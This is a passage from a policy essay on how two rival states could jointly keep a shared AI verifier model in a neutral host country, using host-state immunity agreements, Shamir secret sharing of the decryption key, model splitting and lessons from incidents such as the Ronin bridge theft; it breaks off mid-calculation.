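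Resident guards from both states would probably help more, since A's guards would have a strong reason to watch B's. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union ran Spandau prison in Berlin together from 1947 to 1987, with warders from all four countries inside and their soldiers taking monthly turns outside. The arrangement lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but it also made any change very difficult. The three Western powers were willing to free the last prisoner, Rudolf Hess, but the Soviet Union refused, and he died there at 93. A similar veto would protect the verifier from unilateral modification, but it must not extend to ordinary requests to run the model.

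Guards can watch the cables and search people for drives, which would make theft harder for N1's staff and for either rival. Guards can't see what a program is doing inside a computer. With guards doing this work, N1 would provide little more than the site and the certifier. It could still block access to the site, so A and B would need legal protection against N1's government.

An international organisation could be the custodian instead. Its multinational staff and governing board would make it harder for one government to order a false verdict. But it would need a building on some state's territory, would have no intelligence service of its own, and would probably employ people from A and B. WHO inspects the smallpox stocks but leaves the United States and Russia to guard them. An organisation that ran the verifier itself would need much stronger security than most international bodies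 have.

### Middle powers as brokers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes middle-sized countries, which it calls AI bridge powers, as possible "trusted brokers" in AI. As brokers, they would use their data protection, rule of law and responsive governance to speed up the adoption of reliable AI. The memo mainly proposes that these countries pool their computers, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. It does not propose that they hold a model for rival states.

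If they succeeded, though, they could be much better custodians than a small neutral state. A partnership with its own frontier model would gain less from stealing the verifier, and its engineers would be more likely to notice tampering. It might also train the verifier, so that neither rival's laboratory had the original weights.

This would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest computing cluster about $20.6 billion. They think pooling resources makes such costs manageable, but acknowledge that the plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. In a dispute over the verifier, Washington could therefore threaten the partnership's supply of chips. Many of the likely members are also American allies, so China might accept them as custodians only if it could choose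 some of the members and keep its own guards at the site.

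## Legal protection against the host state

Even with guards from A and B at the doors, the verifier's building is within reach of the host country's courts, police and soldiers. Someone in N1 could take the weights, or stop others from using them, in four ways. A judge could order it, for example if a company claims that A owes it money and asks for A's property in N1. Parliament could pass an emergency law that freezes the site or puts a ministry in charge of it. Soldiers from N1's army, an invading army or a rebel group could break in. Or the police could arrest the engineer who has the passwords, without entering the building.

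Courts sometimes seize property that should be immune. In October 2012 a Ghanaian judge detained the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship, at the request of an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine bonds. Warships are normally immune from such orders, but the judge thought Argentina had waived its immunity in the bonds' terms. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release that December. Officials who carry out a court order or an emergency law may not believe they are breaking any promise, because both look lawful inside the host state.

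### How a state makes premises inviolable

The usual legal defence is inviolability, a duty on the host not to enter, search or seize protected premises or property. Section 3 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) is the standard model. It makes the UN's premises inviolable and protects its property from search, confiscation and any other interference, "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". The quoted wording matters for the verifier because it covers new laws as well as court orders.

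The Convention protects only the UN. Other international organisations sign headquarters agreements with their host countries. The UN has one too, and since 1947 American police have needed the Secretary-General's consent to enter its New York headquarters. Two states can also write a treaty for a single building. The host then has to make the treaty part of its national law, because its judges and police apply national law.

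All of these rules protect a guest from its host state, so they would not apply if N1 owned the weights. N1's courts could then treat the verifier like any other government property. A and B should therefore own the weights jointly, or set up an organisation to own them, even if N1's staff run the machine.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online and borders Russia. In June 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a data centre there. According to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the "data embassy" concept*, the aim was to keep the state working through a huge cyberattack or an invasion, if necessary by running its services from abroad. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up "data embassy" in Luxembourg* listed the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents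 among the ten databases chosen. Public cloud companies could have stored the files, but a Luxembourg official told Euronews (2019) that his government provided "data center services along with immunity".

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote their own terms for the site because they considered the treaty that protects embassies, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, insufficient for hosting data. Despite its nickname, the site is not legally an embassy. Under the terms, which the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) reproduces, no Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter the rooms without the approval of Estonia's representative. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and its data count as state archives, which nobody may search or seize. Luxembourg must protect the rooms as well as it protects its own, keep them in working order and give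 them the priority it would give an embassy if communications fail.

The main exception is that Luxembourg may presume Estonia has approved entry if a fire or another danger needs immediate action. The Vienna Convention gives the host of a real embassy no such permission, and a fire at the American embassy in Moscow in 1977 illustrates the risk of granting it. American officials suspected that some of the Soviet firemen were KGB officers. The agreement also gives no immunity to individuals, so it would not prevent Luxembourg's police from arresting an Estonian technician.

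One clause of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg applies if nobody can tell who represents Estonia, as might happen after an invasion. Luxembourg must then protect the archives as it would its own and hand them over only to a legal representative. The host of the weights could face a similar problem if rival states A and B fell out and each demanded them.

Luxembourg is an easy host for Estonia because the two countries are allies in the European Union and NATO, and Luxembourg has little use for Estonian pension records. N1, by contrast, might find a frontier model very useful.

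### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The verifier is more like the reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of nuclear fuel, that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA describes this "bank" as a supplier of last resort for member states that cannot get uranium on the market, so many states may depend on a deposit held in one of them. The host agreement, signed in 2015, appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016).

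| | Data embassy | Uranium bank |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the deposit | Estonia | IAEA |
| Who may enter without the owner's consent | Emergency crews | Emergency crews, Kazakh safety regulators and the Kazakh company that operates the store |
| Record of those entries | Not required | The operator must log them and report them to the IAEA |
| Protection from new laws | Not mentioned | Stated expressly |
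| Immunity from arrest | None | IAEA officials and visiting experts, but not Kazakh citizens |
| Ending the agreement | 24 months' notice | A year's notice before each ten-year term ends, or a year's notice after a serious breach |

Kazakhstan also agreed that the IAEA may put its own locks and seals on IAEA property and install equipment to detect theft or forcible seizure. Kazakhstan must give the bank's supply of electricity and other services the same priority as that of its own leading institutions. This closes a gap in inviolability, since a host can shut down a machine by cutting off its power without entering the room. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the IAEA to move the bank abroad, Kazakhstan must pay for the move.

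The wider right of entry is tolerable for uranium because the bank holds at most 60 large cylinders, which an inspector can count and weigh. It would be much too broad for the verifier, because the operator's staff could copy the weights during routine maintenance and the log would record only the maintenance.

### Russian reserves at Euroclear

Euroclear, a Belgian company, holds securities for banks and governments around the world. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union froze the reserves that Russia's central bank kept at Euroclear. The company still held €204 billion of frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, as Mamaev (2026) reported in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*.

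At first, all EU member states had to agree every six months to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen, so any one of them could have ended the freeze. In December 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) added a freeze based on emergency economic powers. It needed only a majority to pass and can last as long as the economic risks do, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the assets would now stay frozen even if the sanctions lapsed.

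Neither Euroclear nor Belgium could have stopped this alone. If N1 belongs to a bloc like the EU, the other members can outvote it and pass a law that binds it, whatever it promised A and B. Either the whole bloc would have to accept the host agreement, or the parties would need a host outside any such bloc.

The depositor's remedies have so far been slow. Russia's central bank challenged the regulation in an EU court in February 2026. According to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026), the bank complained that the regulation also prevents it from protecting its rights through the courts. The bank has some support from legal scholars on the EU's powers. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argued that the Council had used an economic power for what was mainly foreign policy.

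Russia has also put pressure on the custodian. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank about €200 billion in damages, and in October a court there rejected another complaint from Euroclear, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026). Euroclear had meanwhile sued in Belgium to block the ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026). A company that ran the verifier could face the same kind of conflict if a court in A ordered it to hand over the weights and a law in N1 forbade it.

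The dispute has also led to a request for the kind of search that A and B should fear. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the bank asked a Belgian court in November to send a bailiff and an IT expert into Euroclear's headquarters to look for evidence that Euroclear had helped EU officials amend a regulation. Lawyers will argue the case in February and March 2027. The court can consider the request because Euroclear is an ordinary company whose offices are not inviolable. A similar search of the verifier would be as dangerous as a burglary, because the IT expert could copy the weights onto a portable drive.

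### UN premises in Yemen and East Jerusalem

In September 2026 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, seized a compound in Mokha that several UN agencies shared. The staff had already left and were safe, but some of what they left behind, including fuel, appeared to be out of the UN's control, according to Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026). Yemen had joined the 1946 Convention decades earlier, but that did not protect the compound from a movement at war with the country's recognised government.

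Israel, which also joined the Convention, has a functioning government and courts. In December 2025 its police and city officials entered the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, without permission, saying they had come about unpaid property tax. The agency's head reported that they cut off communications and took furniture and computer equipment. UNRWA's staff had stopped working there early that year because of an Israeli ban, but the UN maintained that the compound was still inviolable. Israel disagreed, and in January 2026 its crews began demolishing buildings on the site. A host that wants to enter can often find a reason why the protection doesn't apply, so A and B should expect it to claim that taxes are unpaid, safety rules have been broken or the building is no longer in use.

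Physical security does not protect the staff who work at a site. On 31 October 2026 the UN announced the death of Mohammad al-Shami, who worked for its human rights office in Yemen and whom the Houthis had held since June 2024. His family said he had died more than a month before they were told, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Demands Probe into Death of Its Employee in Houthi Custody* (2026). In June the UN had demanded the release of 73 detained staff, according to NewsYemen's *الأمم المتحدة تطالب الحوثيين بالإفراج الفوري عن 73 موظفًا لديها*. The verifier's engineers could face the same kind of pressure, and coercing one person with a password may be enough to gain access to the weights.

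### What a court can give back

Inviolability still gives useful protection. Police forces leave thousands of embassies and UN offices alone, partly because their governments want their own diplomats to be safe abroad. Hosts also have reputations to protect. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the Estonian site fitted its plan to make the country a centre of digital trust, and one raid would ruin that. Kazakhstan seems to have gained some standing as a custodian, since RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June 2026 that people had mentioned it as a possible home for Iran's uranium. If N1 broke its promise, A and B would have a clear breach to take to arbitration and to other governments.

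But arbitration comes after the harm, so its value depends on whether the harm can be undone. Argentina got its ship back. The EU could unfreeze Russia's reserves at any time, and money could make up for the lost interest. According to Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026), EU leaders decided in late 2025 to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead of using a loan backed by the Russian assets, so the principal is still there to return.

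Nobody can restore the secrecy of copied weights. A tribunal could order N1 to delete its copy, but neither A nor B could confirm that N1 had kept no others. The tribunal would also act too late to prevent the copying. The Estonian agreement allows each side two months just to appoint an arbitrator, but a thief can copy the verifier in about two hours.

The law is therefore most useful against denial of access, which N1 can end by reopening the doors. It can only deter theft, but it helps somewhat against unilateral modification, because A and B can check the hash and reload the approved file once they are back inside.

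### Leaving the host nothing readable

If A and B keep the key outside N1, police who seize the encrypted drives can't read them, and no judge or minister in N1 can force anyone there to unlock them.

That doesn't protect the weights in a running machine, but most memory chips lose their contents within seconds or minutes of losing power. The operators could therefore fit the doors with a switch that cuts the power when somebody forces them open. A false alarm would interrupt the states' use of the model for a few hours while the operators reloaded it and checked its hash. The UN's staff had enough warning to leave Mokha before the Houthis took the compound, and with similar warning the verifier's operators could shut down the machines and destroy any readable copies. The switch wouldn't stop an engineer from copying the weights under threat while the machine was running normally.

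N1 would still have stopped the verifier from working. To guard against this, A and B need another encrypted copy and a spare machine in a second neutral state, N2, with its own host agreement. N2 should not belong to the same bloc as N1. The EU's regulation froze the Russian central bank's assets in every member state at once, so moving some of them to another member state would not have protected them.

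### Six clauses for a host agreement

A and B could borrow much of the wording from Luxembourg and Kazakhstan, but they would need stricter rules on entry and better protection for staff. In plain words, the main clauses might be:

1. A and B jointly own the weights, the machines and the records. N1 provides the building and gains no rights over anything inside it.
2. N1 will not enter the site, or search, seize, copy, freeze or switch off anything there, by government order, court order or new law, unless A and B both agree in writing. This applies even when the site is empty or the parties are in dispute.
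3. In a fire or similar emergency, the operators cut the power to the machines before N1's crews go in, unless lives are at risk. Guards from A and B accompany the crews, and N1 reports every entry to both governments within a day.
4. N1 will protect the site, supply it with power and communications as reliably as its own most important ministries, and admit the staff of both states. It will not block a request from either state to run the verifier.
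5. N1 will not arrest, search or question anyone over their work at the site, whatever their nationality, unless A and B both consent.
6. N1 may end the agreement with 24 months' notice and will not release the weights to A or B alone. If N1 breaks the agreement, either state may have the machines wiped at once and the work moved to N2, at N1's expense.

The fifth clause goes further than Kazakhstan's agreement, which leaves Kazakh citizens open to arrest. N1's parliament might object to giving some of its citizens partial protection from its police. A and B could avoid that objection by not employing N1 citizens in jobs with access to the weights.

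The sixth would be the hardest to negotiate. Both existing agreements send disputes to three arbitrators, who could later decide whether N1 had broken its promises and who should pay, but the wipe would have to happen before they ruled. If either state could order a wipe alone, A could invent a breach to shut down the verifier just before a check it expected to fail. With a spare machine ready in N2, this would delay the check by about a day. Without a spare, B would do better to insist that both states approve the wipe, and accept that N1 might copy the weights while the two states argued.

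## Splitting the decryption key

Keeping the decryption key outside N1 means the host can't seize a readable copy from storage, but someone still has to hold the key. If A holds it alone, A decides when anyone may load the verifier and can decrypt any copy it obtains. If each government has a complete key, each can decrypt the file in secret. The alternative is to divide the key so that several parties must cooperate to recover it.

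Cutting the key into pieces works badly. If A took the first 32 characters and B the last 32, each would know half of the key, and losing either half would lose the whole. Physical locks can do better, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's own method gives each of them one number.

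### A line and two points

The simplest version of Shamir's scheme hides the secret as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets a different point on the line, called a key share. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the line and read off the secret. One share isn't enough, because any number of lines pass through a single point.

The scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 11, for example, 13 becomes 2, and −8 becomes 3. Suppose the secret is 7 and the technicians pick 3 at random as the slope. The line is then

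f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11),

and the shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

The holders of the shares at x = 1 and x = 2 can now recover the secret. Between their points the value changes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

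Someone with only the share 10 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the technicians chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets are still equally likely. Even a faster computer couldn't narrow them down from this share alone.

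Splitting a real 256-bit key requires a prime larger than any 256-bit key, and each share is then about as long as the key. For a threshold of three, the technicians use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of t requires a polynomial with t − 1 random coefficients. The technicians can also make extra shares later without changing the existing ones.

### Choosing the threshold

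With n shares and a threshold of t, a thief needs t shares. Someone who wants to block access must withhold n − t + 1, which leaves only t − 1. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one means that a thief needs one more share and a blocker needs one fewer. Shamir suggested n = 2t − 1, which makes the two numbers equal. With five shares and a threshold of three, for instance, thieves and blockers both need three.

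Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that giving everyone a veto can paralyse a group. A and B would have that problem if each held one share and the threshold were two. Neither could open the weights alone, but either could stop the verifier from being loaded, and a fire in one government's safe would destroy the key for good.

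Giving N1 a third share and keeping the threshold at two removes both problems. If A withholds its share, B and N1 can still load the verifier, and the key survives the loss of any one share. N1 can't open the weights alone, which makes it a much safer partner than a neutral state that holds the whole key. But A and N1 can now open the weights without B. If N1 is secretly working for A, as Crypto AG was for the CIA, A has the two shares it needs to do so.

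A second neutral, N2, makes that kind of collusion harder. Shamir noted that important people can hold several shares, so a company's president might count for as much as three executives. A and B could take two shares each, give N1 and N2 one each, and require any four of the six shares to open the weights. A and B together have four shares, so they can open the weights. Either one can also open them with both neutrals, but not with just one, since that makes only three shares. The neutrals have two shares in total, so they cannot open the weights by themselves or block A and B when those two agree.

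| | A and B, threshold 2 of 2 | A, B and N1, threshold 2 of 3 | A, B, N1 and N2, threshold 4 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that can open the weights | A and B | Any two | A and B, or either of them with both neutrals |
| What A needs to open them without B | B's share | N1's help | Help from both neutrals |
| What A needs to keep B out | Nothing more | N1's help | Help from one neutral |
| Shares that can be lost safely | None | One | Any two |

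The full list of groups that can recover the key is called the access structure. Adding N2 has made theft harder, because A now needs both neutrals to steal the weights, but it has made blocking easier, because A needs only one of them to keep B out. Suppose each neutral has a 10 per cent chance of secretly siding with A, and that the two decide independently, which close allies might not. With N1 alone, A has a 10 per cent chance of being able to steal the weights and the same chance of being able to block B. With both neutrals and a threshold of four, the chance of theft falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of blocking rises to 19 per cent. Lowering the threshold to three would reverse these figures, to 19 per cent for theft and 1 per cent for blocking.

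### Any group that can open the weights can copy them

No choice of neutral parties or distribution of key shares can guarantee both that nobody copies the weights without A's consent and that A can't stop B from using the verifier. Any group that recovers the key can decrypt the weights, whether to run an agreed check or to keep a copy. The first guarantee therefore requires every group that can recover the key to include A. The second requires at least one such group to leave A out, and that group could also copy the weights without A's consent.

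A might try to regain its veto by agreeing to an access structure that lets B and the neutrals recover the key, but insisting that the encrypted file stay in a vault that A's guards help to control. A would then have a veto if its guards could keep the vault shut, but if B and the neutrals could open it without them, they could take the file. The same reasoning applies to a rule that A's inspectors must attend every decryption, since A could block decryption by not sending them. To allow use of the weights without allowing copying, the parties would need something other than a key, such as hardware that runs the model without releasing it.

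A and B can still use the access structure to choose whose cooperation a cheat would need. If A's laboratory built the model and A is well ahead, A will probably demand a veto, and B will have to decide whether a verifier that A can block is worth having. If the states trained the model together, the four-of-six arrangement looks like a reasonable compromise.

They can also set a stricter rule for changes than for use, because a six-week delay to an update is usually much less harmful than a six-week delay to a check. The official machine could require both governments' signatures before it accepts a new version, even though B and the two neutrals could load the existing version without A.

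### Making, checking and replacing shares

Keeping the shares secret does little good if somebody knew the whole key before the technicians divided it. Under the obvious method, in which one machine generates the key and prints the shares, anyone who rigged the machine would have the key from the start.

A and B can avoid this by each making part of the key. In the small example, A could secretly choose the line 4 + x and B the line 3 + 2x. Each gives every holder the value of its line at that holder's point, and the holder adds the two values:

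| Holder's point | From A's line | From B's line | Share (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| x = 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| x = 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

These are the same shares as before, because the two lines add up to 7 + 3x. A knows only that its part of the secret is 4, and B knows only that its part is 3, so nobody has yet seen the 7. If the secret is the private key of a key pair, technicians can encrypt the weights with the public key while the private key exists only as shares. The technicians would still have access to the unencrypted weights during this step, so guards would have to watch it however carefully the parties made the key.

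A holder might also hand in a false share. If the holder at x = 2 gives 3 instead of 2, the slope comes out as 4 and the secret as 6, and the file decrypts to gibberish. With a third share available, the parties can try each pair until one produces a file with the right hash. In a two-of-two scheme there is no other pair to try, and A could refuse access while blaming a damaged drive. If the parties publish a hash of every share when they make it, anyone can see which holder's share is wrong, though not whether the holder damaged it deliberately.

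Thieves can also collect shares over several years. Shamir proposed replacing the shares regularly without changing the secret. In the example, the holders could add the values of the line 2x to their shares, which turns 10, 2 and 5 into 1, 6 and 0. The new line, 7 + 5x, still crosses the axis at 7. A thief who combines the old share at x = 1 with the new one at x = 2 gets 3 instead of 7.

Replacing the shares protects the key only against thieves who can't collect enough of them between two changes. The holders must also destroy their old shares. If A and N1 both keep theirs, they can combine them ten years later, whatever the parties have done since. Removing a neutral is difficult for the same reason. Shamir pointed out that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can no longer access it, and N1 can't prove that it kept no copy.

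### The moment of reassembly

To use the key, the holders have to combine their shares. Shamir imagined a machine for signing company cheques that accepts three executives' cards, makes a temporary copy of the signing key, uses it and destroys it. Between signatures the machine holds no secret, so anyone may inspect it. But while signing, it holds the complete key, and a hidden program could save a copy that would work without the shares.

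The verifier is exposed for much longer than a cheque machine, because its weights stay readable for as long as it runs. The holders must meet once a year if A and B use it for one week a year, but only after a restart if it runs continuously.

If the verifier runs continuously, a key holder who objects to how the operators are using it also can't switch it off by withholding a share, because the machine has already decrypted the weights. A split key therefore controls only who can start the model, and the parties need other rules for how it is used afterwards.

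### The internet's root-key ceremonies

People from many countries, including China, already share control of a key on which much of the internet relies. The Domain Name System translates website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the translations are genuine, and those signatures all depend on a single root key. The key is managed by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which is part of ICANN, an American nonprofit. About four times a year, key holders travel to a public ceremony where the root key is used to sign the material the system needs for the following months.

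IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that contains the key. It also splits the storage key that protects the backups among seven other people, any five of whom can recover it. By the formula above, five officers would have to stay away to block a ceremony, but three of the backup holders could block a recovery. The policy therefore favours access in routine use and secrecy for the backups.

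The policy addresses several weak points in secret sharing. The device generates the storage key internally, and no person or organisation may ever hold all of it. Backup holders must prove every year that they still have their shares. If staff lose track of a card or backup device while moving a new root key between sites, they must treat that key as compromised and never put it into service.

The holders are an international group. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, among other countries. One of the seven backup holders is from China and two are from the United States. A Russian served as an officer from 2010 to 2023. The holders are technical specialists who take part as individuals, and none may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone.

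Both facilities, however, are in the United States, one in California and the other in Virginia, according to an account by the head of the organisation that runs the ceremonies, presented in Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Foley (2025) announced that the April 2026 ceremony would be held at the Virginia site. The officers' smart cards stay in a safe inside the facility, and each officer leaves with only a metal key to a deposit box, according to a presentation published by RIPE (2020), the European internet registry. IANA's policy document gives the PIN, which is the same for every card.

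Staff can therefore do without the officers in an emergency. If too few officers can attend and the current signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. Staff had already drilled two boxes whose holders had resigned (IANA slides, 2020). During the pandemic that year, four officers handed their credentials to IANA employees, who held the ceremony on their behalf. IANA had good reason to allow this, because expired signatures could disrupt the internet for everyone. But with these exceptions, the threshold guards against a rogue employee much better than against whoever controls the building. A and B would need to take their shares home and leave nothing at the site that could replace them.

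IANA can also replace a root key. The system switched to a new one on 11 October 2026, and IANA will revoke the old one in January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. If somebody stole a root key, IANA could replace it in the same way, and the stolen key would become useless once computers stopped accepting it. A and B can put a new key on the verifier too, but that doesn't help if a thief has already opened the file or kept an old encrypted copy along with the old key.

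### A proposal for allies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes splitting the key to a frontier model among governments. A group of countries would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to every founding member, and decrypting them would require two-thirds to agree.

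With one share per country, that means a threshold of six out of nine. Any four members could block access. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes on ordinary decisions but only one of the nine shares, so it would need five partners to open the weights. Forethought intends the split to guard against American defection, for example if Washington seized the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. But six of the other eight members could open the weights, and so copy them, without the United States.

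Those risks may be acceptable among allies who already share intelligence or depend on one another for chips. The proposal would not work between rivals without large changes. China could join later but would not be a founding member, on the note's assumption that the United States would refuse. If China received a tenth share and the threshold rose to seven, the original nine members could still open the weights without it. China would need the help of six American allies, or of five and the United States.

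Splitting the key also gives little protection while the model is running. Half of the project's computing would take place in the United States, where the weights would be unencrypted on American machines. Forethought therefore proposes giving leaders from all the founding members access to switches that shut down the data centres. A switch could stop a government from using a seized data centre, but not from keeping weights it had already copied. Forethought labels the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

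### Splitting the model itself

The parties could divide the weights instead of the key, so that no single machine ever holds the whole model. Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed this in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). In their example, Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who finishes the calculation. Neither can run the model without the other, and the method requires little more computation than running the model normally.

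It is much less secure than a key share. A single share of a two-part key reveals nothing about the key, but Bob already has most of a working model and can try to train a replacement for the missing layer. To measure how much training this would take, Martic and colleagues trained image classifiers and game-playing systems, erased part of each, and retrained them until they performed as well as before. For the two image classifiers, full recovery took about 40 per cent of the original training. Recovering most of the performance often took much less.

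The bridge-powers memo estimates that a leading model might cost $6.6 billion to train in 2028, and 40 per cent of that would be about $2.6 billion. That would deter a criminal group but perhaps not a major state. The researchers stressed that their figure is only an upper limit on the attacker's cost, because they tried just a few ways of retraining. They found partial recovery easier in the classifier whose layers had shortcuts between them, and modern language models have similar shortcuts. Bob also sees what Alice's layer produces, and if he knows what went into it, he can train a replacement on those examples.

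The effort needed to replace the missing part hardly depended on its size. Resizing every layer of one classifier, which changed the number of weights about tenfold, made no significant difference. This suggests the parties might protect a model by withholding only a small piece, provided they choose the right one. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) develops a similar idea for companies that want to publish a model but still control its use. The owner keeps a small portion of "critical compute" that every run requires and releases the rest to the public. If that portion is small enough, several parties could operate it jointly.

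For the verifier, A and B could each hold the large part while N1 and N2 jointly controlled the small one. Cheng shows that no design of this kind can be perfect, since a user who gets unlimited authorised answers can eventually reconstruct what the model does. The owner must therefore limit the number of answers. A would see more than the verifier's few hundred one-word verdicts a year, which alone would seem to fit within almost any limit. It would also see the numbers that its part of the model exchanged with the neutrals' part. There could be thousands of these for every word of the logs, and they could reveal far more than the verdicts.

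Model splitting also gives every holder of an essential part a veto, unless somebody else has a copy of that part. Nobody seems to have shown that it works for a model like the verifier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found relatively little work on splitting models for shared control and called for more trials. Until somebody runs those trials on large language models, A and B would be safer treating a missing layer as a way to delay a thief than as a substitute for encryption.

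## Whether the key holders are independent

Dividing a key among several holders makes theft harder only if stealing one share doesn't help a thief steal the next. In Shamir's scheme, fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about the key, however the thief got them. But people set a threshold of five because they expect five thefts to be much harder than one, and they may be wrong if the holders have something in common. If three holders bought the same model of safe and it has a flaw, a thief who finds the flaw can steal all three shares with little more work than stealing one.

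Engineers make the same assumption when they run copies of a program on several computers so that the service survives a break-in at some of them. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) states that such designs assume the copies fail independently and share no vulnerability. *PatchyBFT* (2026) points out that if every copy has the same bug, an attacker can easily exceed the number of failures the system was built to survive.

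### The Ronin bridge

A cryptocurrency bridge lets people move money between two networks by locking it on one and issuing matching tokens on the other. The Ronin bridge served Axie Infinity, an online game made by Sky Mavis. Nine computers, called validators, each had a private signing key, and the bridge released money once five of them had signed a withdrawal.

Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, one short of the threshold. A separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran another. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game had so many users in November 2021 that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help handling free transactions, and the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The following March, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, hackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and through that gained access to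 the company's four validators. They then used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

On 23 March 2022, the thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth about a dollar each) in two transactions. Locke (2022), in *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars*, put the total at around $622 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals and found out six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

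Sky Mavis raised the signing threshold from five validators to eight and began adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100. It called the small number of validators the root cause of the breach. That seems only partly right, because nine validators would have been enough if nine separate parties had run them. Even 100 would be too few if one company could sign for most of them.

### Signing keys and decryption shares

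Ronin's validators held signing keys, whereas the verifier's key holders would hold shares of a decryption key. Each validator signed separately and the bridge counted the signatures, but decryption shares must be combined to recover the key. Even so, a thief has much the same task in both cases of gaining use of enough secrets from holders who are supposed to be separate. Ronin is an even closer match for unilateral modification, because the official machine would accept a new version of the verifier only if both governments had signed it.

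The verifier's key holders need their shares only when the operators load the model, so they can keep them offline, for example on smart cards in safes, where the shares can't respond to requests. This is an advantage over the Axie DAO's validator, which was online and signed some requests automatically, so an old permission could produce a signature.

In other ways the verifier is worse off than a bridge. Ronin's users eventually noticed that money was missing, but a thief can decrypt a copy of the weights without removing anything. A bridge can also limit how much money leaves in a day, whereas a recovered decryption key opens the whole file at once. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, catalogued 72 bridge hacks and estimated that a tight limit, with an emergency stop after an hour, would have cut total losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million.

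### What links do to the odds

Suppose that each of nine holders has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, and that the thief needs five. If the holders fall independently, there are 126 ways to choose which five fall, so the chance of exactly five is

126 × 0.05<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.000032.

The chances of six or more add very little, and the total is about one in 30,000.

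Now suppose that one company runs four of the nine, so that a single break-in, still with a 5 per cent chance, takes all four shares. The thief then needs only one of the other five, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 per cent. The chance of theft becomes

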